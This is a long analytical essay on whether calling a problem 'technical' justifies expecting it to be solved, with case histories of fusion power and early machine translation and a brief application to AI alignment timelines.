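# "It is a technical problem, so it will be solved": the historical record of the claim

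## The inference from "technical problem" to "will be solved"

A problem is technical when people think solving it requires new knowledge or engineering more than a change in law, politics or behaviour. Building a nuclear fusion power station is a technical problem in this sense, but persuading two countries to share a river is not. People who discuss technical problems often infer that someone will solve them. They grant that the thing does not work yet, but describe the difficulty as "only" technical and plan as though the solution were on its way.

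The habit belongs to a wider faith in technology. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a belief that technology drives social change and is superior to every other way of solving problems. It finds an earlier form of that belief in the "Californian Ideology" that Barbrook and Cameron described in 1996. The inference from "technical" to "will be solved" is narrower, and a person can accept it while rejecting the doctrine, because it involves no comparison between engineering and politics. As an argument it runs:

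1. The only thing that stands in the way of X is a technical problem.
2. People solve technical problems, given time and effort.
3. Therefore people will solve this one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that people solve technical problems. If this means all technical problems, the conclusion follows, but the premise is a very strong claim. If it means most of them, the conclusion is only that this problem will probably be solved, and someone has to count solved and unsolved problems to support even that. Premise 1, that the problem is technical, can also be false, as when an obstacle that engineers considered technical turns out to be largely political.

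### Five claims in one

The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks. "It will be solved" can mean any of these:

1. A solution is possible (the possibility claim).
2. Someone will find it eventually (the eventual claim).
3. Someone will find it by a stated time (the dated claim).
4. It will come by the route that people now expect (the route claim).
5. People will be able to afford it and will use it (the use claim).

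If a problem will be solved by a given date, it will be solved eventually, and if it will be solved eventually, it can be solved. The reverse inferences don't hold, so even strong evidence that a problem can be solved doesn't establish that it will be, or when. The best evidence of possibility is an existence proof, a working instance in nature or the laboratory. A bird in flight proves that something heavier than air can fly, but it is not evidence of when people will fly or what a ticket will cost.

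An invented case shows how far apart the claims can come. In 1890 a mill owner wants a leather drive belt that lasts forty years. Suppose that nothing in chemistry forbids such a belt. A tanner promises one by 1900, by way of a new tanning bath. The bath fails. Soon afterwards the mills put an electric motor on each loom and stop buying belts, and the tanner gives up the search, as does everyone else. The forty-year belt was possible all along. But nobody ever found it, by 1900 or later, and the expected route led nowhere. Had someone succeeded in the end, the belt would have cost more than a motor and no mill would have bought it. (The mill owner, meanwhile, has power at the looms and no complaints. Whether the problem "was solved" depends on whether the problem was the belt or the power.)

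Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers completed most of one in 1991. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The claim that the machine could be built was therefore probably true from the start. The claim that it would eventually be built also came true, but about 170 years later, when nobody needed it for calculating.

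### Whatever the laws of nature permit

The strongest general argument for the inference comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In his terms, a "task" is any transformation of physical things from one state to another, and a "constructor" is anything that can cause the transformation and remain able to cause it again. Car factories and chemical catalysts are both roughly constructors. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit short of perfection on how accurately something could perform it, or on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so.

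Suppose a task is possible in this sense but nothing ever performs it. This may be an accident of history, or the obstacle may be what Deutsch calls parochial, a shortage of knowledge or wealth. Both are consistent with the task being possible. The only other explanation is an obstacle that would remain whatever anyone learned. But a true statement that such an obstacle exists would express a law of nature, and that law would make the task impossible, which contradicts the assumption. So a possible task faces no such obstacle, and people can achieve anything that the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge.

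In *The Bright Side*, an extract from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch applies this to medicine. He argues that a sick person is a physical object, and that no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health. Every disease therefore has a cure that someone could discover, except for certain kinds of brain damage that destroy the knowledge making up the patient's personality.

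The argument is short because much of it rests on the definition, which excludes permanent obstacles to possible tasks but doesn't establish whether a given task is possible. An undiscovered law might forbid it. Deutsch concedes that physics as normally practised can rule a task out, but can't show that it is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. He observes that past quarrels over whether aeroplanes or nuclear power were possible had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science.

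The argument implies nothing about timing, because deadlines and budgets are part of the task. Reading notes on David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduce the relevant passage, in which the choice between "forbidden" and "achievable" applies to a transformation "in a given time with given resources". Curing a disease within ten years on the present budget is therefore a different task from simply curing it, and may be impossible even when a cure is possible. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015), a later paper in the same programme, states explicitly that a possible task may never be performed, because nobody may ever build the constructor and supply it with the right materials.

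Deutsch, the most thorough defender of the possibility claim, goes further and rejects outright any claim that sets a date for a solution. He regards optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Deutsch, Joe Walker raised a line in the book that seemed to promise human immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that a statement of the form "humans will solve this within X years" is a prophecy, and that if the book contained one it was a mistake, because the future depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. A forecaster of energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, since foreseeing the discovery would have meant already having made it. Deutsch likewise holds that people could rationally expect that the Moon project might succeed, but that nobody could have given the odds until far into the work.

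Deutsch also retells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that in that time the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch's moral is that the way out may be one that nobody has yet conceived, which is a reason both to hope and to distrust the route claim. But the prisoner has a deadline, and a solution that physics permits will be of little use to him if nobody thinks of it within the year.

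### If the search goes on

A solvable problem will eventually be solved only if people keep working on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes this condition in his technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his account, funding and fashion affect which capabilities come sooner, but humanity still obtains the neglected ones, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

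The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices, so the mill owner's belt is not a counterexample. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. A capability might be consistent with physics but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not achieve it. Or people might be able to develop the necessary technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Someone who expects research to stop before the work is complete can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met.

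Sandberg adds that any civilisation has only finite time and resources. The number of conceivable machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting, since what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted. That seems fair, but the conjecture then depends heavily on what counts as "important" or "significant". No failure so far can refute it, because it sets no deadline and a defender can always reply that the missing capability was unimportant or that people have not yet searched for long enough.

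The conjecture does not include a date, and the lags in Sandberg's own examples run from decades to centuries. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few hundred years before anyone built a helicopter. Bostrom also notes that a civilisation that obtains a capability need not use it in any particular way, or at all. The conjecture therefore supports only the claim that a solution will eventually be found if the search continues. Anyone relying on a solution by a certain year needs another kind of evidence, and the obvious place to look is the record of earlier promises.

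### Remembered cases and counted cases

The record is easy to misread because people remember successes more than failures. This is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when people remember or choose cases because of how they turned out. Inventions that worked are all around us, while most of those that failed left little behind. Suppose that forty projects set out to solve technical problems and ten succeed. If people later remember all ten successes but only six of the thirty failures, the success rate will seem to be 63% (ten of sixteen) when it is actually 25% (ten of forty).

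People also remember sceptics selectively. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper in September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is still told because Rutherford was wrong, and sceptics who correctly dismissed other schemes left no such story to tell.

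The bias can also run the other way. Walker collects old books about the future, among them Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, mainly as a reminder not to prophesy. A collection made for that purpose will contain more failed predictions than a fair sample would. Deutsch also selected his example by outcome, replying that the successful predictions were more impressive. He cited Jules Verne, who argued around 1870 that there must be land at the South Pole because icebergs come from glaciers and the southern seas have more icebergs.

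The remedy is to choose the set of cases before looking at their outcomes. A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the present one, and a base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. In the example of the forty projects, the base rate of success is 25%. But the base rate depends on the class chosen. If sixteen of the forty had steady public funding and eight of those sixteen succeeded, then a new project with steady public funding belongs both to a class with a base rate of 50% and to the larger class with a base rate of 25%. Choosing between these classes requires an argument about which features affect the outcome, not just arithmetic.

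Deutsch would object to the whole procedure. When Walker asked whether base rates should guide estimates of the risk of human extinction, Deutsch answered "absolutely not", except where a good explanation supplies the probability, as it does for rocks from the asteroid belt. Deutsch's reason, that nobody can foresee new knowledge, applies equally to forecasts of invention. This is a serious objection to treating a base rate as the true probability that a new problem will be solved, but it does less to defend the inference itself. Anyone who argues from past successes that people solve technical problems is already appealing to a frequency, so it is reasonable to ask what that frequency is.

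### Why the inference matters for AI

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that the developers did not foresee and cannot check. Many people regard alignment as a technical problem, and some of them conclude that it will therefore be solved.

A late solution to most technical problems is still worth having. A cure that arrives thirty years after its promised date helps everyone who falls ill from then on. Lateness could matter much more for an alignment method, because developers might have released systems capable of irreversible harm before it arrives. So people need to assess whether alignment will be solved by a deadline set by the progress of AI. Bostrom makes the general point in the 2019 paper that even if every technology people can develop is bound to come, the order still matters, and protective technologies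 should ideally precede the destructive ones they guard against. According to Sandberg, Bostrom first introduced this principle to explore how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies might affect the risks. The use claim matters too, since a method that developers find too slow or too expensive to apply would leave their systems unchanged.

### The seven cases

The inference can be tested on seven problems: fusion power, machine translation, flying cars, cancer, a vaccine against HIV, the disposal of nuclear waste, and the Moon landing. In each case, people called the obstacle technical, and somebody made a confident, recorded claim that anyone can now check against what happened. The seven include claims that came true as well as claims that didn't, because a list of failures alone would have the same fault as Walker's shelf.

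These seven cases are famous, and famous cases are not a representative sample, so a success rate calculated from them would mean very little. Large collections of scored forecasts are a better source for that. Case histories can show which of the five claims held and which failed, and whether a promise failed because the science proved difficult or because the money ran out. Each one therefore covers what people claimed, what they knew at the time, what happened, and why. Including what they knew guards against hindsight, because a feature that became visible only after the outcome can't help anyone judge a problem that is still open.

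## Fusion power

A fusion power station would make electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join into heavier ones. Governments have paid for fusion research since about 1950, and physicists have repeatedly predicted the year fusion power would arrive. Several of those years have passed, and as of late 2026 nobody has built such a station.

The easiest reaction to use joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original pair. The missing mass becomes 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, a few million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns. The neutron carries 14.1 million of this and the helium nucleus 3.5 million.

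### Hot, dense and held long enough

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. In a gas, that requires a very high temperature, at which electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. Physicists usually measure plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Even in a hot plasma, most collisions don't result in fusion, so the plasma has to be dense enough and hold its heat long enough for many nuclei to fuse.

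In 1955 John Lawson, who worked at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, calculated how much of each is necessary. Take a cubic metre of plasma containing *n* nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, at temperature *T*. The neutrons escape, but a magnetic field can hold the charged helium nuclei, which then heat the fuel. The plasma contains heat equal to 3*nT*, and loses it over a characteristic time *τ*, the energy confinement time. It stays hot unaided, a condition called ignition, if heating by helium at least matches the leak:

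(*n*²/4) × *R* × 3.5 MeV ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*

Here *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature *T*. Rearranging gives:

*nTτ* ≥ 12*T*² / (*R* × 3.5 MeV)

Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, *R* grows about as fast as *T*², so the right-hand side hardly changes and the triple product *nTτ* alone measures how close a plasma is to ignition. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, include the heat lost as radiation and get a minimum for ignition of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at 14 keV or about 160 million degrees. For the fuel to release just as much energy as it absorbs, the minimum is 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but no density or confinement time can make up for too low a temperature.

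The gain, *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in, but "put in" has several meanings. Scientific gain counts only the heating that reaches the plasma vessel or the fuel target, and a scientific gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. A power station also has to cover its losses in making that heating and in turning heat back into electricity. A station that converts heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and electricity into plasma heating at 50% efficiency, needs a gain of 4 just to keep itself running. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant will probably need a gain of at least 20 if it uses magnets and at least 100 if it uses lasers.

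### The Sun and the bomb

Two examples had shown that fusion was possible before anyone promised a fusion power station. The Sun has run on fusion for more than four billion years, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but neither resembled the reactor engineers needed to build.

Gravity holds the Sun's plasma together, which takes the mass of a star. The Sun also burns so slowly that its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap, and it shines brightly because it is enormous. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is meant to produce some two thousand times as much per cubic metre. A hydrogen bomb avoids the confinement problem because a fission bomb compresses and heats the fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. The Sun and the bomb proved that fusion releases energy on a large scale, but they did not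 show how to hold a plasma at 160 million degrees inside a building, or how long it would take to learn.

### Bhabha's two decades

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) reprinted his words in an anniversary booklet. Bhabha said that no basic scientific knowledge showed controlled fusion to be impossible. He called the technological problems "formidable", but reminded the audience that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier. He predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner".

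Bhabha had gone from saying that fusion power was possible to predicting when it would arrive, based only on the example of fission. Fission was a poor guide because a neutron has no charge and can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature. Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium that needed no heating and no magnetic field to confine its fuel. Twelve years after it first ran, Soviet engineers had a small fission power station running.

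Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported the forecast in a stronger form, as useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that it was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, described fusion as a long-range project. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, someone asked Bhabha at the next Geneva conference how much longer the work would take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." The forecast as worded in his speech was about sixteen years out, if one counts the two megawatts that a European machine briefly produced in 1991. Fusion still does not supply useful electric power, half a century after the date Time reported.

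### Neutrons at Harwell

By then Britain had announced a success and withdrawn the claim. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, passed a large electric current through deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed, or "pinched", the plasma. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) recounts what followed. In August 1957 the machine began to give off neutrons, as fusion would. On 24 January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told 400 journalists that the number of neutrons was about right for fusion, but that nobody had definitely proved where they came from. When the journalists pressed him for a figure, he said he was "90 percent certain". One headline the next morning read "A Sun of our own!"

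*Nature* also welcomed the results, publishing them with an editorial that congratulated everyone on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction" (quoted in Austin, *Captain First Officer*). Within four days of the press conference, a member of Parliament had asked for a plain-language account of the "successful experiment" (Hansard, 1958).

Lyman Spitzer, founder of the American fusion programme, pointed out that the reported numbers did not fit the theory and suggested that an unknown mechanism was at work. Less than four months after the press conference, the Harwell team issued a correction. The neutrons came from instabilities, in which the plasma column kinks and breaks up. These create strong electric fields that accelerate a few nuclei to high speed while most of the plasma stays far too cold. Later figures from Wurzel and Hsu imply that ZETA's triple product was about half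 a million times too small for its fuel to return the energy it absorbed.

ZETA had provided feedback, meaning information from a trial about whether an attempted solution works, but the feedback was ambiguous. Good physicists misread it for months and needed outsiders and better measurements to correct their mistake.

The forecasts at the second Geneva conference that September were more careful. Peter Thonemann of the ZETA team expected that physicists would know within ten years whether fusion could generate electricity, and would need another ten to learn whether it could do so economically. Cockcroft agreed. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, thought that fusion could work but did not expect it to have practical importance in the twentieth century, and he was right. His reasons included the damage that neutrons would do to a reactor's materials and the resulting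 cost.

Eduard Hintz, who attended as a young physicist, explained the origin of the famous twenty-year estimate to the IAEA fifty years later. He said journalists would not accept "we don't know", so fusion scientists said "20 years or more", a period over which nobody could foresee anything. Hintz thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers. In an interview published in 2005, Lawson said that most people used to talk of fusion in twenty years or so, and that they still did.

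### The plasma that leaked

Once physicists had learned to suppress the worst instabilities, they found that heat still escaped much faster than simple theory predicted. Small-scale turbulence was carrying it across the magnetic field. In most ring-shaped machines of the 1960s, the loss followed a rule called Bohm diffusion, under which a stronger magnet helps far less than that theory predicts. A reactor with such losses would have been too large to be practical.

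Progress came with the tokamak, a Soviet design in which external magnets and a current in the plasma together produce a magnetic field that spirals around a ring. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported temperatures of around 1 keV in a tokamak called T-3. Western colleagues doubted the figure, but a British team took a laser instrument to Moscow and confirmed it the following year. Laboratories elsewhere began building tokamaks almost at once.

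In 2025 Wurzel and Hsu updated their compilation of results from published experiments. These are some of the triple products in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (Britain) | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT (United States) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
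| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET (European, in Britain) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

From ZETA to TFTR the figure rose almost 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years for 38 years, a pace that few technologies have matched. TFTR's 1995 record was within a factor of four of the minimum for ignition. No tokamak has beaten it since, although the earlier trend would have taken one to that minimum before 2000. In 2008, when the record was thirteen years old, the foreword to the IAEA's booklet still gave a doubling time of 1.8 years.

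The triple product also overstated TFTR's performance. Its best plasma was much hotter than the ideal, which raises *nTτ* without a matching increase in fusion. TFTR's scientific gain peaked at 0.27. JET had a lower triple product but reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997, with a peak fusion power of 16 megawatts. JET later set records for energy in a single run, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. The gains in those runs were lower, at 0.33 and 0.37, because the aim was to sustain the plasma for longer. Sixty-nine megajoules is about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, roughly what an electric heater gives off in a day.

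### Five schedules and an act of Congress

By 1976 American fusion officials were attaching conditions to their target dates. The US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which set out five levels of effort, called Logics, and gave each a date for a demonstration reactor. This plant was meant to show that fusion could supply electricity reliably and at a competitive cost.

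| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | An arbitrary level, for basic understanding | Possibly never |
| II. Moderately expanding | New projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | Ample but reasonably limited | 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 |

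The planners treated Logic III as the reference case. They put the cost of reaching a demonstration reactor at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $75 billion today. Even with all the money the programme could use, they expected it to take until about 1990, fifteen years after Bhabha's deadline.

Congress then turned a conditional date into a national goal. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980, called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. It projected spending of about $20 billion over twenty years. The act didn't provide that money, and later Congresses never appropriated it. Oil prices fell, the Reagan administration had other priorities, and nobody built either machine.

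In the early 1980s, physicists began heating medium-sized tokamaks strongly with particle beams and found that confinement got worse as the heating increased. The results looked bad when extrapolated to a power plant. In 1982 a German team working on the ASDEX tokamak discovered that under some conditions the plasma switches to a state that holds its heat much better, called the "high-confinement" mode or H-mode. Other laboratories soon reproduced it. The 1976 plan could not have included either discovery.

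### ITER's moving dates

ITER is the tokamak that was supposed to follow TFTR and JET. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan discussed the idea in 1985, design work started in 1988, and the partners chose a site in France in 2005. ITER has a target gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

When the ITER partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. They moved that date to 2019 in 2010, and to 2025 in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 has research operation starting in 2034, so the start was ten years away in both 2006 and 2024. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 2034 milestone requires a more complete machine than the brief first plasma in earlier plans. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, when a large energy gain becomes possible, is a better measure of the delay. It was 2027 in the 2010 schedule, 2035 in the 2016 schedule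 and 2039 in the 2024 schedule, so it slipped twelve years over a fourteen-year period.

ITER's partners make its parts in different countries and ship them to France, where workers found faults in sections of the vacuum vessel and in the cooling pipes of the heat shields. These faults and the pandemic delayed the project, and its cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Plasma turbulence had little to do with the delay. By contrast, teams built TFTR, JET and their Japanese counterpart in about six years each.

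### Breakeven, by laser

A different kind of machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, was the first to reach scientific breakeven. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that crush a peppercorn-sized pellet of fuel. The fuel burns in the instant before it flies apart. NIF's managers had aimed to reach ignition by 2012, but it took until 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light yielded 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. In April 2025 NIF reached a gain of 4.13, the highest in Wurzel and Hsu's update.

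According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), NIF's lasers drew about 422 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, more than 130 times what the fusion released. The comparison is a little harsh, because NIF exists mainly for weapons research and its lasers are old and too inefficient for a power station. But besides better lasers, a laser power plant would need a gain of around 100 and would have to shoot several pellets a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day.

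### Where things stood in late 2026

Private companies now give the nearest target dates for fusion power. Investors put $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The leading tokamak company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts. Its demonstration machine, SPARC, relies on a new type of superconducting magnet. Doubling the magnetic field allows about sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, other things being equal, so SPARC can be far smaller than ITER. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to be running in 2025. In August 2026 the chief executive said it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). A few days later the company's head of content wrote that operation would begin "in coming months" (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident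 we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's results as projected for 2027.

SPARC's designers aim for a gain above 10, so the reactor could fall well short of that and still pass 1. They also dealt first with the riskiest component, the magnets, which were outside reviewers' main worry. The company had tested thirteen of the main magnets by August. Breakeven in SPARC is therefore a much better supported forecast than Bhabha's. The company's larger promise, a commercial plant called ARC in the early 2030s, rests on computer models of a machine that has not been built. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports that some researchers want results from a working reactor before they believe the models.

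Helion Energy, in Washington state, has set the boldest date, promising to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Helion uses magnetic pulses to drive two plasmas together, and plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water. In 2021 the company expected its seventh prototype to produce net electricity in 2024. Gibney reported that, as of June 2026, no team had built a reactor that ran continuously or produced a surplus.

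Scientists outside these companies mostly agree about what is missing. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps twenty seconds, too short for any grid operator to buy. Materials are another problem, as Teller foresaw, because neutrons at 14 million electronvolts knock atoms in steel out of place and make it brittle and radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a fault inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months.

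Another problem is the supply of tritium fuel, which is very scarce in nature and decays with a half-life of about twelve years. The world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian reactors, is a few tens of kilograms, while a plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms a year. A plant would have to breed its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons always miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that multiplies them. Researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions.

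Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant will produce net electricity by the late 2030s. Cowley expects commercial reactors around the middle of the century, after about ten years of testing early plants. That is again more than twenty years away, though Cowley has far better evidence than anyone had in 1955.

### Was it the money?

Defenders of fusion attribute its delay to a lack of funding. They mainly cite the 1976 plan, which partly supports them. The plan warned that a practical system "might never be built" at a low, flat level of funding. Adjusted for inflation, US spending on magnetic fusion peaked around 1980 and had fallen by more than half by the late 1990s. For most of the time since the mid-1980s, it has been below even the Logic I level. Logic III assumed four large tokamaks in succession, and the United States built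 only the first, TFTR. The 1998 date depended on funding that did not come, so it should not be counted among fusion's broken promises.

The triple product supports the reply better than the plan does. It rose while governments paid for larger and larger machines, and stopped rising when they postponed the next one. More money in the 1980s would very probably have brought breakeven in a tokamak sooner.

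The claim that $15 billion would have bought a power station by 1998 is much harder to support. The programme that would have received the money wrote the plan, with advice from the laboratories that would have spent it. ERDA also said that the date would depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding, and it made Logic III conditional on "adequate progress". Its planners noted that optimistic or pessimistic assumptions changed the projected date substantially, and that they could not work out whether a faster programme would be riskier overall. Nobody can test the claim directly. ITER is the nearest thing to a test of generous funding, and it has fallen more than a decade behind schedule, though a less unwieldy partnership might have done better with the same money.

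The reply also fails as a defense of Bhabha's twenty-year forecast, which specified no budget. If politicians did hold fusion back, the obstacle was never only technical, and a forecaster in 1976 who wanted to name a year had to predict what Congress would do as well as how plasma would behave. Hintz came to a similar view, telling the IAEA in 2008 that fusion had become "most of all a political issue".

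More money for tokamaks would have tested mainly the physics anyway. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and public acceptance as equally important requirements for commercial fusion, and a high gain does not guarantee cheap electricity. If the United States had built its demonstration reactor, utilities could have learned what fusion power costs, which nobody yet knows.

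## Machine translation

Machine translation means using a computer to translate text from one human language into another. Unlike fusion power, it did arrive, but about half a century later than first predicted and by a different method from the one its promoters were using.

Human translators show that a physical object, the brain, can translate. But they can't describe the process in enough detail for anyone to program a computer from their description.

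### A message in Turkish

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, prompted much of the early research with *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to some two hundred acquaintances. In it he described a wartime colleague who deciphered a coded message of about a hundred words without knowing it was in Turkish. The colleague thought he had failed because the letters he recovered meant nothing to him. Weaver inferred that languages share statistical patterns, and wondered whether a computer could treat a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols".

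Weaver knew that ambiguous words were a difficulty. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees a page through a slit one word wide can't tell which is meant. If the slit also shows enough words on either side, the meaning becomes clear. He wanted researchers to find the smallest number of surrounding words that would work often enough to be useful.

Weaver thought "perfect" machine translation almost surely unattainable and was pessimistic about literature, but he thought a process with a known rate of error was almost surely attainable. He did not predict when machine translation would arrive, but his forecast of what it could achieve has held up well.

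### Two hundred and fifty words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the Russian sentences onto cards, and a printer produced translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules.

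The rules relied on code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its entry had the code 141, which made the computer check the preceding word for a 241 or a 242. *Nauka*, "science", had the code 242, so the computer picked the second meaning and printed "science of".

In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins later reconstructed how the team had prepared the sentences. The dictionary held only what the chosen sentences needed. No entry had more than two English equivalents, and the rules could use only neighbouring words. The sentences included no questions or negatives, and few needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks. Many were about chemistry and shared a pattern, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", so the system could have translated similar ones if someone had added the words. For the more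 impressive general sentences, the linguist Paul Garvin had fitted the codes to each one.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown University side of the project, then predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He also estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. Like Bhabha the following year, Dostert had one working example and assumed that a much harder problem would be solved on a similar schedule.

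The demonstration attracted money. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. The new team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and abandoned it.

### The box in the pen

In 1951 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By the end of the decade he thought his colleagues were chasing an illusion. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story about a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finds it.

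Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into most languages has to choose between them. Any reader of English chooses the playpen at once, and Bar-Hillel asked how. Readers already know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and they combine this with the sentence to rule out the writing pen. Grammar can't settle the choice, since both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Widening Weaver's slit can't settle it either, because nothing in the paragraph gives the size of anything.

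Choosing between two meanings of "pen", a writing tool and an enclosure, can require knowing the relative sizes of objects. A dictionary can list both meanings but can't supply that knowledge, and a rule that picks a meaning from nearby words can't supply it either. Bar-Hillel imagined a program that correctly chose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand" because of the word "inkstand". The program would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen."

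Colleagues usually replied that someone could put the missing facts into the machine. Bar-Hillel answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know indefinitely many facts, because they infer most of them when needed. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a computer draw such inferences when a person would.

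Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like this might be rare in scientific writing. But as long as they sometimes turned up, a translation service that promised human quality would need a person to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. A program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. But four words with three possible meanings each are enough to leave 81 combinations, and those four may be the hard ones. He thought the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few per cent would remain out of reach.

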